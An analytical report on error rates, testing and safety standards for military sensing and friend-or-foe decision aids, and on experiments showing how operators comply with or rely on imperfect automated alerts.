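Even a ratio is hard to settle, because nobody knows beforehand who is aboard. If 99 in every 100 harmless contacts are fighters with a crew of two and the other is an airliner carrying 200 people, a mistaken attack that kills everyone aboard causes about four deaths on average, with the airliner accounting for half of that average. An average based on past military incidents could easily leave the airliner out. The harm from missing a real threat is uncertain too, since another defence may stop the weapon or the weapon may hit a crowded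 ship.

A fairly small disagreement about the cost of killing friends or passengers can change where the radar points. In the two-contact example, a single 90 per cent look at B saves nothing when a false alarm costs 50. If a false alarm costs 40, the look saves 0.7, more than the same look at A, so the radar would point at B instead.

Someone must also decide whose judgement to use. Fighter crews know what it is like to face a missile with a poor radar picture, and Langheim's method is a practical way to draw on that knowledge. But airline passengers bear part of the risk and took no part in the study. Setting the ratio means deciding who should bear how much danger, and commanders and governments have a better claim to make that decision than the engineer who sets β.

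Designers can set a limit on an error, such as a maximum chance of attacking a friendly aircraft, instead of choosing a penalty for it. A dual variable would then adjust the penalty until the program met the limit, as it does for radar time. An acceptable rate of accidents may be easier to discuss in public than the value of a life. But a stricter limit on one kind of error may cause more of the other kind, so the limit still implies a penalty.

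### When the formula leaves something out

A program with an incomplete reward may do what its designers asked and still disappoint the crew. In Lu and colleagues' 2025 study of adaptive scheduling, the network tracked known objects more accurately than any of the fixed schedules it was compared with, and earned a higher reward. But it took longer to confirm new objects than fixed schedules that spent less than 90 per cent of their time tracking. Lu and colleagues note that raising β would shift the balance. A crew worried about a surprise attack would want to know about the slower confirmation before accepting the network as the better scheduler.

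An average score can hide a delay in tracking a new object, even though the delay would matter greatly if that object were a missile. In the first test in the 2026 results, optimisation scored better than the network but took an average of 20.3 seconds to start tracking a new object, compared with 6 for the network. A jet flying at 600 metres a second covers more than eight kilometres in the extra time. The delay hardly affected the score because new objects were rare. At 30,000 points per cycle, it adds about 170,000 points for each new object, but spread over 10,000 cycles that is only 17 points in an average cost of about 18,000.

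Minimising tracking error also directs sensors to the wrong distance. When all objects had equal weight, Lu and colleagues' network spent the most time on the farthest ones, because their positions were the least certain. Langheim's aircrew wanted the reverse, asking in every case for the same or lower accuracy as range increased. The network had learned its task well, but its measure of error, variance in square metres, is a poor substitute for what a pilot needs to know.

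Other omissions would show up only in combat. If the reward includes no penalty for transmitting, keeping the radar silent doesn't raise the program's score, even when silence hides the aircraft. Nor does taking a second look at a doubtful label if the reward has no term for identity.

Adding the missing terms helps, but each one needs a weight. Langheim describes an earlier scheme by McIntyre that arranged 91 US Air Force goals in a network, from achieving control of the air down to searching, tracking and identifying. The designers had to state how much each goal contributed to the ones above it. With that many judgements, a few are likely to be wrong, and it may be hard to tell which.

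Designers can at least find out which judgements matter by varying the uncertain costs and checking whether the schedule changes. In the two-contact example, the best place for a single imperfect look depends on the cost of a false alarm at B. If there is time for two looks, both are better used on B for any false-alarm cost between about 10 and 380, so people could disagree widely about that cost and still agree on where to point the radar.

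## How low must the error rate be, and can testing show it?

The relative cost of a miss and a false alarm affects more than where a radar points. It also determines how strong the evidence should be before software or a crew labels a contact hostile. As before, the best label is the one with the smaller expected loss. If p is the chance that the contact is hostile, the crew should label it hostile when

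p · cost of a miss > (1 − p) · cost of a false alarm

or, written as odds, when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The odds depend on the base rate and on the evidence about this particular contact. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be from a hostile contact than from a friendly one. Putting that into the inequality gives the threshold:

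likelihood ratio > (friendly contacts / hostile contacts) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The Defense Science Board reported about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles in Iraq in 2003. At those rates, if missing a missile is ten times as bad as mistaking a friendly aircraft for one, the likelihood ratio must exceed 41,000/9 × 1/10, or about 456, to justify identifying a track as a missile.

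Few single pieces of evidence are that strong. In the earlier example of a working IFF set, silence had a likelihood ratio of 50. With these base rates, silence alone raises the chance that a contact is a missile to only about 1 per cent. The crew would also need evidence, independent of the silence, that a missile is at least nine times as likely as a friend to produce.

A contact that only just passes the threshold still has a 10 in 11 chance of being friendly. Anyone who thinks it wrong to fire at such a contact either doesn't believe that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, or expects the crew to have a third option, such as calling on the radio or looking again. If commanders required every hostile label to be at least 90 per cent certain, which treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 41,000.

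The right threshold also changes from hour to hour. Suppose five missiles and ten friendly aircraft are near a battery during an attack. If the losses from each kind of error stay the same, the likelihood ratio needs to exceed only 0.2, so the crew should treat a contact as hostile unless the evidence favours a friend by at least five to one. A threshold set for the monthly average would be far too strict during that attack, while using the attack's threshold on a quiet afternoon would put friendly aircraft in grave danger. Crews can also misjudge which situation they are in, as the watch on USS Gettysburg did when it thought that all friendly aircraft had landed.

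### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The base rate also determines how far a crew can trust a hostile label. Suppose software detects every missile but labels a friendly aircraft hostile on 0.1 per cent of sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise 41 false alarms and detect nine real threats, so 18 per cent of its hostile labels would be correct.

| False-hostile rate per sortie | False alarms | Hostile labels that are right |
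|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% |

These rates are illustrative, not Patriot's measured performance. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, but that figure leaves out wrong labels that nobody acted on. It also includes flights that may never have come within a battery's range.

In a heavier attack, a much larger share of the same software's hostile labels would be correct. If Iraq had fired 414 ballistic missiles, as many as the United Arab Emirates counted in about a month in 2026, a false-hostile rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce 41 false alarms, but 91 per cent of hostile labels would be right.

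It also matters whether the error rate is per observation or per flight. Several batteries might each observe the same flight many times. If there were four million possible observations of friendly aircraft, software that labelled 99.99 per cent of them correctly would still mislabel 400. Many of those errors would probably involve the same few aircraft, so fewer than 400 flights would be in danger, but a buyer could not work out how many from the accuracy figure alone.

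### Severity and probability in the American standard

The US armed forces have a general method for judging such risks, set out in the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list a system's hazards and give each one a severity category and a probability level. A table combines the two into a risk level.

An accident is catastrophic, the highest category, if it could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million. A fighter costs far more than that, so losing one is catastrophic even if the crew eject. Shooting down an airliner with 290 people aboard falls into the same category as killing one pilot. The next category, critical, includes permanent partial disability and losses of $1 million to $10 million.

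| Probability level | Example figures | Risk if catastrophic | Risk if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium |

The example figures come from an optional appendix, which lets engineers measure probability per flight hour, per missile firing, per year or in other ways. That choice can change the risk level. If the false-hostile rate is 1 in 41,000 sorties and every false alarm ends in a death, the probability per sortie is classed as remote and the risk as serious. Per observation, with four million observations, the probability is classed as improbable and the risk as medium. Over the whole campaign, the chance of at least one such death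 is 63 per cent, which is classed as frequent, and the risk is high. Programmes must record how they define probability, so a careful reviewer could notice the difference.

A high risk can still be acceptable, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further safeguards. Before that authority accepts a high or serious risk, a representative of the system's users has to agree, a safeguard that airline passengers don't have.

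The standard makes little use of probability for software because its drafters considered the failure rate of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and impossible to base on historical data. Engineers instead combine severity with the degree of control the software has to determine how much analysis and testing they must do.

| Software's control | Role | Work required if an error could be catastrophic |
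|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance of safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information that an operator must act on immediately | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant | Needs someone to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without code analysis |
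| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | None |

A decision aid can require as much work as autonomous software even when a person fires the weapon. This is true if the crew has only seconds to act on a label and no other source to check it against, which puts the aid in category 2. With several independent sources, it could fall into category 3. But safeguards can disappear after engineers have made that judgement, as several did on Gettysburg.

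If a programme skips the work required for the strictest level, it must record the risk as high. The manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk. Doing all the work raises confidence in the software but does not show its error rate. Reading the code is also less useful than usual for a neural network, because numbers set by training determine most of its behaviour.

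The 2012 edition of the standard, 882E, is old for a document that has to cover machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Pentagon amended it in September 2023 to address harm to civilians, and that a working group then found 62 gaps in it. They said a new edition, 882F, still needed approval. An Air Force test centre was still citing 882E in May 2026 (Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, 2026). *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes borrowing from a car safety standard because the military one gives little guidance on which precautions suit which level of risk.

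### The British comparison with what came before

Britain has a policy for military AI, JSP 936, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers software that detects and identifies objects as well as software that recommends actions. In 2025 the ministry called it the principal framework for adopting AI safely.

British safety practice often requires people to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. JSP 936 uses the phrase more narrowly. It says designers should, as far as is reasonably practicable, minimise the ways an enemy could attack an AI system and make AI used abroad fit the host country's legal and ethical rules. For safety in general, it refers programmes to older policies and defence standards.

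Its main requirement on error rates is that a programme set performance targets for a defined operating context, then show that it meets them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces a person or an older system, the programme must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to what it replaces may be enough.

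The American method starts with how bad an accident would be, while this part of the British policy compares the new software with the existing crew and equipment. The British comparison is more useful to a commander, who has to use something even if the new software fails its tests. But it requires knowing how often the existing crew and equipment make mistakes, and no public figures show that for air defence. A combined score can also hide a shift in danger, because an aid that misses fewer missiles but mislabels more airliners could score the same as the old system.

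JSP 936 says that unpredictable behaviour and imprecise requirements will make the assurance process itself too risky in some applications, and that programmes must not use AI in them. The cover note describes many of JSP 936's requirements as an "ideal end state" because the tools to meet them were still in development.

### How many error-free trials

Demonstrating a very low error rate takes a great many trials. If software has a true error rate r and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials produce no error is

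(1 − r)ⁿ

To support a claim that the rate is below r with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that this chance is at most 5 per cent. For small r, that gives

n ≈ 3 / r

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. A rate of 1 in 41,000 takes about 123,000 trials without an error, or as many sorties as three invasions of Iraq. If one error occurs, the testers need about 194,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

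Small tests therefore provide little information about rare errors. If a labelling program got 27 encounters right, the same number as the X-62's test intercepts, the result would support only a false-hostile rate below about 11 per cent. Misses are even harder to measure because real attacks are much rarer than friendly flights. Patriot engaged nine out of nine missiles in 2003, but that record is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 28 per cent.

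Recorded flights and simulations make it practical to run many trials. These trials are well suited to finding faults, since one clear error in a replay shows that something needs fixing, but they are weaker evidence that no faults remain. JSP 936 warns that software may respond to features of artificial data that a person would not notice, so testers have to check that those features are realistic too. It also requires separate data for training, testing and final verification, because the software could otherwise score well on examples already used to develop it.

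### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fresh chance for the software to fail. Repeated flights by the same aircraft are not. They have the same shape, transponder and often the same route, so software that labels one flight correctly will probably label the next one correctly too. A rough adjustment from survey statistics is

effective trials = trials / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

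where m is the number of flights by each aircraft and ρ is the correlation between errors on those flights. If 500 aircraft fly 123,000 sorties, each flies 246. With a modest correlation of 0.1, those sorties are worth only about 4,800 independent trials, which support an error rate of about 1 in 1,600. That is some 25 times worse than the testers seemed to have shown.

Correlated errors also matter in service. Even when the average error rate is low, a shared fault can cause several mistakes on the same night, as on USS Gettysburg.

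Conditions can change after the tests end. Suppose software meets the target of 1 in 41,000 on the aircraft its developers tested. In a new theatre, 1 per cent of friendly flights are of a kind that was missing from the tests, and the software labels a tenth of those hostile. Those flights alone raise the false-hostile rate to 0.1 per cent, which is again 41 false alarms in every 41,000 friendly flights. JSP 936 therefore requires tests at and beyond the edge of the intended conditions. It also requires new tests of old and new behaviour after an update, because retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well.

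Faulty training data can cause misses as well as false alarms. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, traced how bad data could lead a ship's AI aid to let an attack through or to attack something harmless. Their report is a student project based on scenarios, so it identifies possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

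An enemy is a harder problem than changing weather or unfamiliar aircraft, because an enemy can deliberately exploit the software's errors. If software misses one flight profile in 10,000 and an enemy discovers which one, every attack could use that profile, and the average miss rate from earlier trials would be almost irrelevant. An enemy could also imitate a threat to provoke defenders into firing at friends or wasting missiles. Testers can employ people to search for such weaknesses. If they find none, that is encouraging, but it can't be converted into an error rate, because a different team might have found one.

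### Are machine learning errors a different kind of error?

In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue that machine learning fails in ways people do not expect because it works differently from human judgement. Training adjusts a mathematical function until it fits a set of examples, and the function then estimates answers for cases between them. It tends to do well where examples are plentiful, but it also produces answers for cases far from any example, often with high confidence.

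They illustrate this with hypothetical military cases in which software errs without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. In one, software ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles enemy sites from earlier conflicts, but the pattern now comes from a civilian supply operation that began after the software was trained. In another, software that flags sudden departures from normal behaviour misses a gradual change that would worry an experienced analyst.

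The paper reports no new experiment, so its claims depend on theory and earlier research. The warning about unfamiliar conditions is well founded, but it applies to older software too. In 2003, a descending Tornado jet met Patriot's written criteria for a missile. Somebody could have read those rules and narrowed them, but engineers can seldom do that with a neural network's weights, so they depend more heavily on tests.

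The word "stochastic" can also mislead, because a trained network that classifies images or radar returns normally gives the same answer to the same input. The uncertainty is about which inputs it gets wrong, so a second look under nearly identical conditions may repeat the mistake.

One of their examples depends on ignoring this. They describe a system that inspects an object in up to 30 image patches and judges each patch correctly 95 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one mistake is then

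1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

and Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that users should expect a wrong overall result every time. But even 78.5 per cent is not every time, and the calculation assumes that errors on different patches are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 5 per cent. The real figure for such a system probably lies somewhere in between. The same assumption that makes this inspection system look worse than it is would make a long series of similar test flights look better than it is.

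They also describe these models as returning the most likely answer given their training data. Designers can still apply a threshold to the model's probability that reflects how harmful each kind of error would be. But the probability has to match the real base rate, and training often distorts it. JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects so that a model learns to recognise them. Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, then reports a 99 per cent chance that a contact is a missile. Even if that figure is accurate for the training mix, it means only that a missile is 99 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce that reading. With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties, the actual chance is about 2 per cent. A crew member who saw "99 per cent" on the screen would have little reason to suspect that the chance was so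 low.

People also make confident mistakes, as the crew of USS Vincennes and the F-15 pilots over Iraq did. If a crew and an aid make mistakes on different contacts, that could be an advantage, because each can catch the other's mistakes. But the crew would need their own evidence and enough time to use it.

### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

Good testing depends on people who can choose difficult cases and report unwelcome results. In the United States, much of that work falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

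That capacity has come under pressure as the work gets harder. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* says that the workforce, facilities and procedures for testing must keep pace with autonomy and AI. In the same year, the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). Most of those posts presumably had nothing to do with testing, so the total does not measure the effect on testing.

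Congress's auditors found that staff cuts had allowed weapons to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, as Scanlon (2026) reported in July in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In August the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. The Pentagon says cutting the test office will save money, while critics expect expensive mistakes, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

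None of this coverage links the cuts to a particular sensing aid or a friendly fire incident. Even a fully staffed office could not have flown 123,000 trials for each new program. The office is valuable because it looks for the conditions in which a system fails. Undocumented weaknesses are dangerous because crews cannot allow for them. Without public reports, allied forces and outside researchers will also find it harder to check whether an error rate came from a realistic test.

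### An acceptable rate for what?

The acceptable error rate for a sensing aid depends on the task, the base rate and the alternative to using the aid. In an invented example, an unaided crew labels 1 in 20,000 friendly sorties hostile and misses two of every nine missiles, while an aid detects every missile but labels 1 in 10,000 friendly sorties hostile. Over 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, the crew would make about two false alarms and two misses, and the aid would make about four false alarms and no misses. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors is 22 for the crew and 4 for the aid.

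In a month with just as many flights but no attack, losses from the crew's errors would total 2, and losses from the aid's errors would still total 4. The break-even point is about one missile in 41,000 sorties. The aid could therefore be worth using during a war but not afterwards, even if its error rates stayed the same. A better-trained crew or a repaired IFF system would raise the standard the aid has to beat.

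The acceptable error rate depends just as much on the task. A scheduler that prioritises the wrong contact in 1 per cent of radar cycles may lose a few seconds and correct itself in the next cycle, but software that labelled 1 per cent of friendly sorties hostile would have produced 410 false alarms over Iraq.

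## Do operators rely on decision aids when they should?

A crew's mistakes depend on how often the aid is wrong and on when the crew follow it. They can accept a wrong label they had the means to question, or disregard a correct one. People do both in experiments, and the kind of error they have seen the aid make strongly influences which they do.

### Alerts and silences

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, separate two behaviours. Compliance means acting when the aid raises an alert. Reliance means getting on with other work while the aid is silent. For software that labels tracks, an alert is a hostile label and silence is the absence of one. Each behaviour ought to depend on a different number:

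chance that an alert is right = true alerts / all alerts

chance that a silence is right = correct silences / all silences

An operator who has seen many false alarms has reason to doubt an alert and check it before acting. If the aid also misses things it should detect, the operator has reason to keep looking at the raw data even when there is no alert, which takes attention from other tasks.

People do behave roughly this way, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that pools earlier experiments. Participants more often acted on alerts without checking when a larger share of the alerts were true. They also more often accepted the aid's silence without checking when a larger share of its silences were correct. Wrong silences may have prompted more checking than wrong alerts, but the difference could have been due to chance.

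Whether a check is worth making also depends on severity. If a check always reveals the truth, the crew should make one when

chance that the aid is wrong · harm from the error > cost of checking

Suppose an aid misses one missile in ten. Iraq in 2003 saw nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, so only about 1 in 45,000 of the contacts the aid left unlabelled would be a missile. If missing a missile is 10,000 times as bad as the attention lost to one check, the crew are right to leave those contacts alone. During an attack by five missiles among ten friendly aircraft, the figure rises to about 1 in 21, and the crew should check every contact they can. Leaving unlabelled contacts alone, a habit that served them well for weeks, is now dangerous even though the aid is as accurate as before.

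### An alarm that was right 60 per cent of the time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how each kind of error affects the two behaviours, which they took from earlier work by Meyer. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the students had to work out the safe range in their heads. Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a fault.

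One group worked unaided, and the others had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a fault. The perfect version made no errors. The false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 faults but gave false alarms in 32 other trials. The miss-prone version gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. Both imperfect versions were right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

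| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a fault | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Same, when the aid had spoken | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell faults from normal readings (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than twice as long as unaided students to report a fault and were worse at recognising one. They still agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as quickly as to the perfect aid's.

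Misses did reduce reliance, as students with the miss-prone aid paid extra attention to the gauge. Their joystick error before any fault or alert averaged 182, compared with no more than 131 for the unaided students and those with the perfect aid. The extra attention had some benefit, because they went along with the aid's silence in only 5 per cent of the cases where it missed a fault.

Unexpectedly, false alarms also seemed to damage reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid was never wrong when it gave no alert, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them, but their joystick error was 243. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole aid as unreliable. They also consider a simpler possibility, that the students were preparing for the next alert. An alert came in nine trials out of ten, so it was reasonable to look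 at the gauge beforehand.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses, but an experiment on cockpit traffic alerts suggests otherwise. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that miss-prone alerts hurt performance, and that accuracy improved with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss. Dixon and colleagues' aid made 32 false alarms and no misses, and their analysis included only seven or eight students per group. A moderate number of false alarms may be worth accepting, particularly if the operator can check an alert quickly.

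### How reliable is reliable enough?

Two reviews have estimated how accurate an aid must be before it starts to help. Wickens and Dixon (2007) put the threshold at 70 per cent correct, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77. *Separation Management*, a report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, used the size of each effect rather than only its statistical significance, and put the threshold at 65 per cent, with a much wider interval of 39 to 72.

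The lower estimate is based on 34 comparisons from 12 experiments, many of them with students. An aid made performance worse than having no aid in only two of those experiments, both from the same research group. One of the two has the same conditions as the gauge experiment above and is evidently its later journal version. Rein and colleagues point out that they could not have estimated a threshold without these two experiments.

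In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that an aid helped people detect signals when it was right 85 or 96 per cent of the time, but not when it was right 60 per cent of the time.

In military sensing, the percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to whether operators should rely on an aid, because real threats can be rare. Rein and colleagues' data include a combat identification experiment in which a better aid had a large benefit. That aid never missed an enemy but gave the wrong answer for a quarter of friends. About half of the targets were enemies, so it was right 88 per cent of the time. Over Iraq in 2003, an aid with the same error rates would have produced more than 10,000 false alarms for nine real missiles. Its users would soon have stopped acting on its alarms, and ignoring them would nearly always have been correct.

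Both reviews also cover only experiments in which people could see all the raw data. The thresholds therefore don't apply to a crew with a missing data link and a single label on the screen, like the crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Misleading confidence scores in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied a task much closer to military sensing. Its 28 participants flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were pilots with military experience who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

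Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences. In each mission, they had to decide whether each of five tracks was a real target or a decoy. Software combined sensor data from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent for each track. Under the rules, a score above 80 counted as a recommendation to attack. Some scores were deliberately misleading, but participants could check the combined score against the readings from each aircraft's sensors. After each decision, a message showed whether they had been right.

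Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale throughout, averaging 3.82 in the two missions with mostly good advice and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad advice. They also followed less of the advice in the bad missions, but still followed too much of it, because they identified fewer tracks correctly. The differences in compliance and accuracy were both large. Access to the raw data did not prevent the errors, though Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants used it or whether those who did made better decisions.

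Early advice seemed to anchor trust. In one mission, the first three scores were misleading and the last two accurate, and trust stayed about as low as when all five were misleading. In another, the first three were accurate and the last two misleading, and trust stayed about as high as when all five were accurate. But the mission that began well also had three accurate scores, while the other had two, so overall accuracy could explain part of the difference. The paper's design table and results section also give different orders of accurate and misleading scores for two of the missions. The order in the results section fits the trust ratings better, but the conflict weakens the evidence for anchoring.

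It is also unclear whether trust affected performance. Participants' trust ratings during a mission did not significantly predict how accurately they identified tracks. Their answers to a questionnaire after each mission did, with a correlation of 0.41, but by then they knew how many tracks they had got right, so good results could have produced the trust. Scielzo and Lin nevertheless write in their discussion that both measures were related to performance.

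The researchers had also hoped to find physical signs of trust, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors and they lost much of the data. They made some fishing boats hostile to increase the workload, but this had little clear effect. Pilots reported being more inclined to trust technology than the other participants did, but they were also 17 years older on average, so their flying experience may not have been the cause.

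Both researchers work for CAE USA, part of a company that makes flight simulators, and the company paid for the study. It has an interest in tools for measuring pilots' trust, which the paper recommends. That interest is less likely to have biased the finding that bad advice reduced accuracy, since this finding does little to promote such tools. None of the five tracks was a friendly aircraft, so the experiment does not show how readily pilots would attack one on bad advice.

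### Friend or enemy, in nine countries and at West Point

The largest experiment on identifying aircraft with AI advice used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

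In most rounds, participants then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and they decided at random whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some knowledge and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had done well during practice changed their answers less often. A description of extensive testing made people slightly more willing to switch, but it hardly affected those with little trust in AI generally.

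Switching is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, only slightly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting advice from an aid that appears well tested. The curve therefore shows who is open to AI advice, but it is weaker evidence of who trusts AI too much.

A later version of the experiment suggests that people who do this work might perform differently from the public, though Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

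The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public group 52 per cent. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets were also less likely to switch to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that wrong AI advice misled cadets 8 per cent of the time and the public group 18 per cent.

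They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, and the public group in 45 per cent. They conclude that unwarranted distrust was much more common than unwarranted trust. But the 44 per cent is probably not a rejection rate. Each cadet had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch because the AI agreed.

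Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain why cadets resisted bad advice. The comparison cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and they took it three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets also have yet to run an air defence watch. The pilots in Scielzo and Lin's study had military experience, but their average age was 50, so many had probably left front-line flying. Neither study tested a crew that currently does this work together.

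### Explanations, confidence scores and training

Designers have tried several ways to help people judge when to follow an aid. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers disagree on what appropriate trust means and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. The distinction matters because a crew can report well-judged trust in a questionnaire and still make poor decisions.

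Explanations have a mixed record. In *Explanatory tool for decision support on data-fused panoramic cockpit displays*, Coxell, Shorter and colleagues (1995) built simulated air combat scenarios with help from Royal Air Force aircrew and asked participants to pick the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. Some participants saw only each aircraft's type, speed and direction, while others also saw text, graphics or both explaining where its missiles could reach.

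People in the low-trust condition made fewer correct decisions than those in the high-trust condition, especially with text alone. Low trust can therefore be harmful when the information is good. But in a second experiment, participants did not notice when the text explanations were wrong, so encouraging more trust in the aid could have led to worse decisions. They also remembered the hostile aircraft less well when the display included explanations.

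Later US Army research found that explanations had little influence even on people's opinions of a robot. Participants watched a robot work with a team of soldiers, and in some trials it displayed the reasoning behind its actions. The Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that the robot's reliability mattered most to how participants judged it, whether or not they saw its reasoning. Participants only evaluated the robot, so the study does not show whether the reasoning would have improved a decision made jointly with it.

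Confidence scores look more promising because they show the operator which labels to doubt. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, includes three experiments on display formats, in which an aid presented its judgement as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a description in words. The aid improved people's decisions in every format, but those decisions still fell well short of what was possible with the same information. In another study in the thesis, graded judgements did no better than a plain yes or no.

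An operator can benefit from an aid and still miss much of its value. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time, an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person follows the aid in a random half of their disagreements, their joint decisions are right 85 per cent of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. To do better than both, the person has to recognise the disagreements in which the aid is likely to be wrong.

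Telling people how reliable an aid is can change how much they use it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 defence study in which participants who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted and relied on it more than those who did not. Mehrotra and colleagues don't report whether the participants shot fewer friendly forces. In Schuler's experiments, people who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. This small benefit could be useful in a short engagement.

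A claim about reliability can also mislead. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that the experimenters described as extensively tested. This adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so the description changed the cadets' behaviour without giving them a better basis for their decisions. Kahn and colleagues regard the change as a sign of well-judged trust, which it might be with a real aid. The high scores in Scielzo and Lin's bad missions were more harmful, because they encouraged participants to attack decoys.

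Decisions that people made with an aid improved most clearly when they saw information about the situation before the aid's recommendation. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, ran two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, using an aid that was always right in one experiment and right 60 per cent of the time in the other. Some saw information about satellites, weather and the probe's angle of entry before they saw the recommendation.

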